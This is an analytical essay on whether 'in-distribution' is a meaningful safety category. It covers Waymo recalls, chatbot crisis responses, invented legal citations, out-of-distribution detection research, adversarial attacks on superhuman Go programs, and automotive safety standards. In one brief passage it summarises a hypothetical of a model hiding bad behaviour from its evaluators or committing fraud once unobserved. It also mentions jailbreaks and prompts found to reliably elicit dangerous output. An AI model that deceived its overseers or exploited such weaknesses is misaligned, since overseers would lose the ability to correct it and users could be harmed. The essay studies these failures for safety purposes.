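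Plaut recommends stopping and asking for help in unfamiliar situations. The taxi did roughly that, but the help it received was wrong. The November update, which stopped the taxis from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way, could not have prevented this.

Some evidence also suggests that Waymo had too little data on these buses. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the company collected data on the Austin district's buses in December 2025, apparently to help its vehicles recognise them. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a Waymo statement that this work covered various light patterns. School buses were almost certainly in the training data, but particular combinations of lights, viewing angle and traffic may have been rare in it. Only Waymo could check this, and the check would not be simple, because a driving system has many parts and Waymo has not said publicly which of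 them learned the faulty behaviour from data.

### The missing denominator

The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles had no school bus in them, so the failure rate depends on how many stopped school buses the taxis met, a number Waymo's recall report doesn't give. Twelve citations would mean a failure rate of 1.2% if the taxis met 1,000 stopped buses, or 0.012% if they met 100,000.

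The number of violations is also uncertain. The first violation that Waymo traced to the August release led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district could document violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The published local counts, 19 to 23 in Austin and six in Atlanta, come from two cities with only about 11% of Waymo's driverless miles. Waymo's taxis in Phoenix or Los Angeles may have handled school buses better, or fewer people may have been recording them.

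An Austin school police official told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's taxis share their software, so a fault in it can recur in any of them until the company finds the cause and updates the fleet.

### Other Waymo recalls in 2026

Waymo issued several more recalls in 2026, and the freeway ones resemble the school bus case most closely. In April, six taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and began resuming freeway service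 on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 6 November Waymo released an update meant to reduce the taxis' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more taxis entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then halted freeway service nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

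| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before a school bus had finished its stop | Software update | More violations and a new federal inquiry |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded higher-speed roads | Keeping taxis away from places and weather with a high flood risk | Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall |
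| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update and better information about planned closures | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Suspending freeway service | Waymo was still working on a final remedy in late November |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty taxi that detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and slowed down but kept driving. A detector for unusual inputs would not have been enough here, because the fault was in what the taxi did after detecting the water.

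Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a taxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Officers directing traffic and people briefly hidden from view are both common, but the combination is rarer, and a random road test could easily miss it.

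### A good crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
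| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the human benchmark predicts 58.

Waymo chose the method, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

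The school bus violations barely affect these figures. A taxi that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone adds miles to the denominator and no crash to the numerator. When an Austin television station asked about the violations, Waymo replied that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. That may be a good reason to keep the taxis on the road, but it doesn't measure how they behave around school buses, just as a cancer detector's overall score doesn't show how many subsolid tumours it misses.

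The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo's human benchmarks cover only surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports that the data come from urban roads Waymo had already mapped. The data therefore provide little evidence about closed freeway lanes.

### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least that safe takes

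3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first of these distances, but they would meet the standard only if there had been no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so conclusions about them are much easier to draw. At the human rate, Waymo's taxis would have had about 1,000 crashes with injuries. They had about 180, a difference much too large to be chance.

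The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. Waymo's vehicles passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the software release that caused the school bus failures came out the next month, so none of those miles could have revealed the fault. A company that keeps improving its software can't add up the miles from every version unless it can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones in every situation that matters.

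### Chatbot users in crisis

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental-health crisis. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also tested an updated version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations involving each kind of crisis and measured how often its replies fell short of the company's guidelines.

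| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Undesired replies on the hard test, before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 73% | 8% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 23% | 9% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 3% |

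OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations for the test, so the rate of undesired replies in ordinary use was probably lower than 9%. The number of people who received one while showing signs of suicidal intent was therefore probably below 108,000 a week, which is 9% of 1.2 million. An undesired reply also doesn't always cause harm, since it could break the guidelines just by leaving out a recommended step. But even at a rate of 1%, 12,000 of these people would receive an undesired reply every week.

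For real conversations, OpenAI gave only relative improvements, estimating that the update had cut undesired replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people affected would differ tenfold.

The measurements are also uncertain. Software has to find the relevant conversations, and when signs of crisis are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can distort the estimate. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary users, it would add 800,000 people to the count. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improved. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed only 71–77% of the time, so the measured failure rate depends partly on which clinicians the company chose.

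Training data for language models includes many descriptions of people in distress, from novels, medical texts and online forums, but probably far fewer very long conversations with one distressed person. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. Sparse training data could explain this, but models may also follow earlier instructions less reliably in long conversations on any subject. OpenAI's training data could help distinguish these explanations, but outside researchers don't have access to it.

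### Invented citations in court

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases worldwide, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had more than 500 entries by November 2025. That autumn, Charlotin said new cases were arriving at two or three a day, up from about two a week before the spring. At that rate, the database would have more than 1,200 entries by December 2026.

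Charlotin's database collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material from an AI system. An invented citation enters the database only if somebody includes it in a filing, the judge or the opposing side notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. If each of the last three steps happened half the time, the database would contain one in eight of the filings with invented citations. It also excludes invented citations that lawyers catch before filing.

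The entries are good evidence that AI systems invent citations, since a court has examined each one, but they can't show how often this happens. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, and judges have no reason to write about a filing's citations when they are all correct. The rise in cases could come from wider use of AI or from more careful checking by judges, even if the models are improving.

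Asking for a court decision that supports an argument is an ordinary request, and legal citations have a standard form that models learn easily. But models tend to invent rare facts, and the existence of a particular decision is a rare fact unless many other documents cite it. A lawyer may also ask for a precedent that doesn't exist, and then no amount of training data could supply a correct citation. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know the original prompt, the model version, its training data, and whether it could search a legal database. Court decisions about invented citations never include the training data and rarely include all the rest of this information.

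## Whether "in-distribution" is a usable safety category

Even someone with a system's complete training data would need a rule for deciding whether a failing input was in-distribution. An input could count if it lies in the support of the training distribution, lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, or has a high enough density under the training distribution. These rules are exact, and some work well on artificial data, but they give useless or arbitrary answers on photographs and text.

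### Support

The support of a training distribution is everything the distribution can produce. It is known exactly for the concentric spheres but not for photographs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even slight noise puts every possible image in the support.

Suppose a camera's sensor adds a small random error to each pixel, and the errors follow a bell curve. The curve never reaches zero, so an error of any size is possible. An error of ten standard deviations in one pixel has a probability of roughly 10⁻²³, and turning a photograph of a dog into one of a house number would take a great many such errors at once. This will never happen, but its probability isn't zero, so the house number is in the support of a distribution of dog photographs. If everything in the support counts as in-distribution, then every failure is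 in-distribution, and the label gives no information about a failure's cause.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of a training set is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training example. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Every input in the hull is a weighted average of training examples. People often call predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation, and expect extrapolation to be less reliable. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes how engineers who use learned models to search for good designs may restrict the search to the hull for this reason.

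Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that the rule breaks down when each input consists of many numbers. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. A new point from the same ball will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about

2^(d/2) / d

of them. The theorem describes what happens as d becomes very large, so the smaller figures here are only rough:

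| Numbers per input (d) | Training examples needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50 |
| 50 | 670,000 |
| 100 | 11 trillion |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 10⁴⁵⁹ |

Photographs are not spread evenly through a ball, and they may vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. According to Balestriero and colleagues, this does not by itself reduce the number of examples needed. Even when data lie along a single winding line, that number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions the line winds through.

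They also tried the hull rule on a neural network's internal representation of images, which consists of 512 numbers. With only 30 of those numbers, almost none of the test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were in the hull of the training images:

| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

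These are ordinary held-out test sets, which most researchers would call in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also argues that a model has to extrapolate on such data even when the i.i.d. assumption holds. Networks classify most of these images correctly, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of error. Distance from the hull may be a better one. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull but calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited". Some engineers therefore enlarge the hull by a margin, though they then have to choose the margin's size.

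The hull can also include inputs that the distribution never produces. For example, the centre of the two spheres is the average of any two opposite points, so it is inside the hull, but no training point lies there.

### Density

One way to repair the support rule is to add a cutoff, so that an input counts as in-distribution only if the training distribution is dense enough around it. Le Lan and Dinh show that which inputs pass the cutoff depends on how people choose to represent the data.

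Consider a factory camera that inspects square tiles. Small tiles, with sides of 1 to 2 cm, make up 10% of production, and large tiles, with sides of 9 to 10 cm, make up 20%. Density is the share of tiles per unit of measurement, and the engineers can measure either the side or the area:

| | Small tiles | Large tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of production | 10% | 20% |
| Range of sides | 1 cm | 1 cm |
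| Average density per cm of side | 10% | 20% |
| Range of areas | 3 cm² (from 1 to 4) | 19 cm² (from 81 to 100) |
| Average density per cm² of area | 3.3% | 1.1% |

A program that flags low-density tiles as unusual would pick the small ones if it received sides and the large ones if it received areas, although both numbers describe the same tiles. The general formula, for any invertible function f that converts the old measurement x into a new one, is

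new density at f(x) = old density at x / |f′(x)|.

Here f(x) = x², so f′(x) = 2x. The conversion stretches the scale more for large tiles, which spreads them out and lowers their density.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. If the density is positive everywhere in the input space, then for any continuous scores that stay above some positive number, one can re-express the data so that each input's density equals its score. Somebody could therefore make any chosen group of inputs look unusual, even with a perfect model of the distribution. Text can't be rescaled this way, but Le Lan and Dinh note that its probabilities still depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to divide it into tokens.

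Some quantities stay the same however the inputs are measured. Small tiles are 10% of production whether the engineers record sides or areas, so developers can use the share of inputs in a group, provided they define the group first. They can also divide one density by another, because converting sides to areas changes both by the same factor. But the second density has to describe where unfamiliar inputs come from, so developers have to guess what those inputs will be like.

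Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example in which this guess matters. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally improbable for the familiar source. But the unfamiliar source produces values near 3 about 55 times as often as the familiar source, and values near −3 only about 1/3,000 as often. A detector that uses only the density of familiar inputs gives both values the same score.

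### What detectors detect

Most out-of-distribution detectors rely on a classifier that developers trained for another purpose. Some measure how far the classifier's internal representation of an input is from those of the training examples, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Li and colleagues argue that neither is a measure of whether the input came from a different distribution.

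Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to distinguish dogs from cats. They then showed it dogs. Given a random dog and a random familiar image, a distance-based detector ranked the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A network's uncertainty is also a poor guide to whether an input is in-distribution. A network can be unsure which object to name in a familiar photograph that contains several, and it can label an unfamiliar photograph with confidence. In tests on 14 image networks, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

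Larger networks trained on more data did better, but even the largest one had errors that no detector based on its internal representation could remove. Adding an "anything else" category helped only when the unfamiliar inputs resembled that category's training examples. In one experiment, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

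Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss some of a network's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a detector by using the known origin of each image to reject every out-of-distribution image and accept every other one. They tested it in 54 scenarios that combined two network designs with 27 sets of out-of-distribution images. When those images showed new kinds of object, which the network was bound to misclassify, the detector typically still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some in-distribution images. When the out-of-distribution images were distorted or adversarial, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

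A detector for unfamiliar inputs misses a larger share of errors when such inputs are rare, so it contributes less to safety the better the training data match deployment. Suppose a network is wrong about every new kind of object and about 5% of familiar ones. If half of 1,000 inputs are new, it makes 500 errors on new objects and 25 on familiar ones, so a perfect detector, which flags every new object and no familiar ones, catches 95% of the errors. If only ten of the 1,000 are new, the network makes ten errors on new objects and about 50 on familiar ones, and the same detector catches only 17%.

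Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the resulting movements were very improbable under the training distribution, but the pole stayed up. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend predicting whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule, such as letting the pole lean more than 12 degrees.

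Their monitor uses a version of conformal prediction that widens its ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. Over time, the share of misses settles at the chosen level, however the distribution changes. With a target of 5% and an adjustment rate of 0.01, the formula they cite guarantees that the share of misses will be within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 predictions. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so it doesn't rule out a miss when a miss would do the most harm.

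Plaut reports a similar result for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Sophisticated detectors were poor at recognising the change. It worked better to have the agent ask for help after working on a level for a while without solving it, a rule based on whether the agent is succeeding rather than whether the level looks familiar.

### Badly learned regions

Safety engineers already have a way to represent errors on familiar inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw a diagram of nested regions. The largest is the real world. Inside it is the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Inside that is the part of the domain that the model covers, and this innermost region has holes where the model learned badly.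 They illustrate the regions with a system that recognises traffic signs:

| Sign | Position in the diagram | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign, for a car designed for Europe | Outside the operational design domain | The designers never meant the car to handle it |
| A rare sign that appears in few training images | Inside the domain but outside the model's region | Too little data |
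| A sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings | A hole in the model's own region | Poor training |

A detector might flag the Chinese sign as unfamiliar, and more photographs could help with the rare sign. Neither remedy is likely to fix the hole, because the training method causes it.

Hodge and colleagues class the holes as out-of-distribution for the model, even though they lie inside its region. This comes close to making "out-of-distribution" another word for "badly learned". If the term is used that way, models fail only on out-of-distribution inputs by definition, and the claim no longer helps predict where the next failure will be.

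### A strategy that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and the player with more territory wins. KataGo, an open-source program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Before each move, it uses a neural network to look ahead at possible moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, a Go program. The attacker could only make legal moves, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's network. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

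The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won most games even when KataGo looked ahead much further than it needs to beat the best humans:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None (no looking ahead) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

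The attacker loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting this weakness. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so a detector based on the program's uncertainty would have given almost no warning. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same kind of attack works against five other superhuman programs.

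*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had started a small share of the program's practice games, at first one in 1,250, from positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained further, using 8% as much computation as the defended program's training, it won up to 92% of games with a slight variant of its strategy. Another new attacker found a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

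The researchers then trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but still lost up to 90% of its games against the last attacker. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect that training only through self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only itself never meets an opponent that exploits its blind spots. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

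*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) found more basic mistakes in a different kind of Go program, one based on a language model. It used 1,000 pairs of positions in which a small local change determined whether a certain move threatened to capture a group. The program judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs, and in 58.1% it classed the move as a threat both times. This is another case where a small change within the rules leads to an error, though the study doesn't test the ring weakness.

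### Whether the Go positions are in-distribution

All the positions in Wang and colleagues' games are legal, but the readings of "in-distribution" disagree about them:

| Reading | Were the ring positions in-distribution for the original KataGo? |
|---|---|
| Support | Yes, if its practice games could include any legal move |
| Convex hull | Probably not, but nor are most positions that it plays well |
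| Density | Probably not, because practice games rarely or never reached them |
| Data sets | No, because an attacker selected them |

Calling the positions out-of-distribution seems reasonable for the original KataGo, but it explains less about the retrained one, which still lost to new versions of the attack after training on many ring positions. These positions were familiar if described as "a ring of stones", but may not have been if described as "a long ring with a small group inside it". Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between the rings are subtle to human players, who find all of them easy to defend against. Whether a position counts as in-distribution depends on how finely someone describes it, and the training data doesn't determine which description is right.

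### Reasons to keep the category

"In-distribution" still has the same meaning for data sets. The bounds on average error hold for a random test set, and they don't require a rule for deciding whether a single input is in-distribution. Developers can also check whether a later batch of inputs differs from the training data as a whole. Hodge and colleagues defend detectors on related grounds, arguing that a safety case assumes certain operating conditions, so the system needs a way to detect when those conditions no longer hold.

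The category can also separate failures that need different remedies. In *My understanding of the alignment problem*, Dewey sorts the ways capable AI systems could become harmful into two kinds. In "evaluation breakdown", the model already behaves badly during training, but its evaluators can't tell, perhaps because it has learned to hide bad results. Better evaluators would address this. In "high-level distribution shift", the model behaves well in training but badly when its situation changes. For instance, it might commit fraud once it can get away with it. Developers could respond by training on more situations or keeping the system in a restricted environment.

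A commenter objected that everything in the real world is always shifting, so the concept of distributional shift doesn't narrow anything down. If an agent caused no catastrophes in training, any later catastrophe would count as a shift by definition. The commenter compared this to saying that humans are dangerous because they now live in different places from their ancestors. Dewey replied that when a model misbehaves, usually it either behaved that way in training without anybody noticing or didn't train on a similar enough situation.

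The objection succeeds if people decide what is "similar enough" by checking whether the model behaved well. If they decide beforehand, they can use the division to make real predictions, but it leaves out some failures. The small transformer that failed at sums with long carries had trained on extra examples of them, and anybody could see that its answers were wrong, so neither of Dewey's explanations fits. Dewey claims only that the two explanations cover a large part of the possible failures.

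Plaut gives a clearer example of a failure that comes from a change in distribution. A robot learns to make coffee on worktops that hold only mugs and ingredients, and then finds a vase in its way. It can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. It could not learn this from any amount of further practice on worktops without vases, so it has to ask or act cautiously. The small transformer, by contrast, needed a second layer, and asking for help with unfamiliar sums would not have fixed its failure.

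Shift also matters because it can make rare failures common. Suppose tests show that a model fails on at most a share ε of inputs from D, and that no input is more than k times as common in deployment as in D. Then

failure rate in deployment ≤ k × ε.

With a limit of three in a million and k = 10, the failure rate is at most 30 in a million. This is a good reason to measure how the mix of inputs changes. Measuring this doesn't require a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the change k measures is a matter of degree. If an input never occurs in D, no finite k covers it, and the tests give no guarantee.

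### Replacing it with measured competence or harm

Guérin and colleagues would replace the category with a model's scope, the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer:

scope of f = {x : f(x) is correct}.

A safety monitor should detect the network's errors, which are well defined for single inputs, at least where the correct answer is clear. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the advantage of this approach with photographs that they brightened. At one level of brightness, a network's accuracy had fallen by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the photographs correctly. People could disagree about whether those photographs are out-of-distribution, but developers with labelled images can count the errors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors, the ranking depended on whether they scored them on recognising unfamiliar images or on catching errors.

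Nobody knows the correct answers in deployment. A monitor that could always tell whether a classifier was right would need to know a great deal about the task, and its own scope would be limited too. Developers can therefore measure competence only on labelled examples, which come from particular sources. A score of 95% is little evidence of how accurate the classifier will be at a hospital unless we know how its patients compare with those in the test. "In-distribution" is still useful as a claim about how developers collected the examples, but it is no reason to trust the answer to a particular input.

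Another proposal is to rank failures by how much harm they do. The expected harm is the sum, over all kinds of input, of

frequency × failure rate × severity.

This formula doesn't include whether an input is familiar. A common question that occasionally leads to a fatal dose deserves more attention than a bizarre one that produces a harmless error. For ordinary users, the formula seems a better guide than familiarity to what developers should fix, although severe failures may be too rare to measure and forecasts of them can be badly wrong.

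### Users who seek out failures

The formula for expected harm becomes unreliable when users choose inputs to cause a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in 100 million ordinary prompts. If a million people each send one prompt a day, it will give dangerous instructions about once every 100 days. But one person who finds a prompt that always produces them can send it 1,000 times in a day. The daily number of failures is then 100,000 times higher, even though the model hasn't changed.

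This happened with the Go program KataGo, which had been public since 2019 and had many users, including professionals. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its ring weakness before they found it. The lack of known exploits would have suggested that the weakness was unimportant. Once they published the strategy, other people used it to beat several of the top programs.

When people have a reason to attack a system, the effort needed to find a failure is more informative than how often it has failed. Tseng and colleagues measure this effort by the computation needed to train a successful attacker. By that measure, their nine rounds of training helped. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The original KataGo lost 97% of its games when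 examining 4,096 positions. But the attacker from the ninth round, trained with 26% of the defender's computation, still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

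## How safety standards and evaluations deal with failures on familiar inputs

Engineers who build safety-critical machines, such as cars and aircraft, rank failures by frequency and harm, so their standards also cover failures on familiar inputs. But the standards depend on developers being able to describe in advance what the system has to do and where it will be used, which is much harder for a chatbot than for a car's brakes.

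### How safety engineers state a claim

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by combining the frequency of a harm with its severity. A system is safe if its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a particular setting. That level is never zero. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers add safeguards.

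A safety claim applies only within the operational design domain, which for a self-driving system might be freeways in daylight and good weather. The domain doesn't depend on the training data or on how common each condition is. If the car fails on a dry freeway at noon, its developers are responsible even if the training data contained no similar scene.

The car also has to recognise when it has left the domain. The National Academies committee points out that a car may use machine learning to check for fog, and this check will sometimes be wrong. The car could then drive in fog while its software treats the weather as clear.

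In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) works through the example of a self-driving lorry on a freeway. Engineers divide the domain into scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left. They list the possible harms and set an acceptable risk of one death per 100 million hours. Then they choose precautions, such as a minimum following distance, and work out how accurate the cameras must be and how quickly the brakes must respond.

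### ISO 21448 and hazards nobody knows about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for cars that break and cars that work as designed but are still dangerous. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification or the system's performance isn't good enough. A network that misreads a common traffic sign falls under ISO 21448, since nothing in the car has broken.

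ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Developers try to find the scenarios in Area 3 and make them safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates scenarios and runs them in a simulator. If the vehicle's navigation software breaks a safety limit, engineers record the scenario, which moves it from Area 3 to Area 2. Once they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, the scenario moves to Area 1.

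"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, so a scenario can be in Area 3 even if the car has encountered thousands like it. Waymo's taxis had often encountered school buses, but their tendency to sometimes drive around stopped ones was an unknown hazard until somebody noticed it.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises what the standard requires. For known scenarios, developers test the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle. They must also show that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, for example by exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. After release, they monitor the vehicles and check whether their earlier estimate of that risk was right.

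The standard covers foreseeable misuse and mistakes by remote assistants, such as when an assistant told a Waymo taxi that a school bus had no active signals. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. An equivalent standard for chatbots would therefore exclude jailbreaks, one of the main ways people make chatbots fail.

The 2022 edition is still in force, but ISO has marked it for revision. On 3 July 2026, ISO began studying a working draft of a second edition.

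### From accident statistics to a driving test

Betschinske and colleagues explain how the standard turns an acceptable risk into a test, using automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind. In the standard's example, the system may not brake for no reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between those collisions is

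B = M / A,

where M is the distance that all cars drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions.

Suppose cars in one country drive 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. B is then 2 million km, the average distance driven per collision. The standard's example uses a Poisson model, which assumes that unnecessary braking events occur independently and at a constant average rate. By the rule of three, the developers would need to drive 3B, or about 6 million km, without any unnecessary braking. The standard also suggests adding a safety factor, which would increase this distance.

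A manufacturer can afford that test, but the same calculation for fatal accidents in more automated cars gives test distances that Betschinske and colleagues call infeasible. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much road testing for cars that sometimes drive themselves as for today's driver-assistance systems. That much testing would keep the cost down, but it could not show on its own that the new cars are any safer. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving required and found that none could fully replace road tests.

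Assuming a constant rate can also hide a subgroup of people who face a higher risk. A car that brakes under every steel footbridge could have an acceptable average risk if such bridges are rare, but anyone who commutes under one would be in danger twice a day. Betschinske and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, and developers have to consider both.

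*When and How Severely* (2026) proposes setting separate limits for each scenario. In its tests of a driving model, one overall limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. The paper also notes that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in the car's path but different risks, if one causes severe errors more often.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the error rate of a component

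ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components in cars, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). ISO published the specification in 2024, and *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) still cites that edition.

Developers who follow the standard derive safety requirements from a definition of the possible inputs, among other things. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that they should also use weaknesses found during operation, so a failure on the road can lead to a new requirement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that reviewers check that each requirement for a data set is clear, verifiable and derived from a requirement for the AI system. For example, if a detector has to recognise pedestrians at dusk, developers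 would specify how many dusk images to collect.

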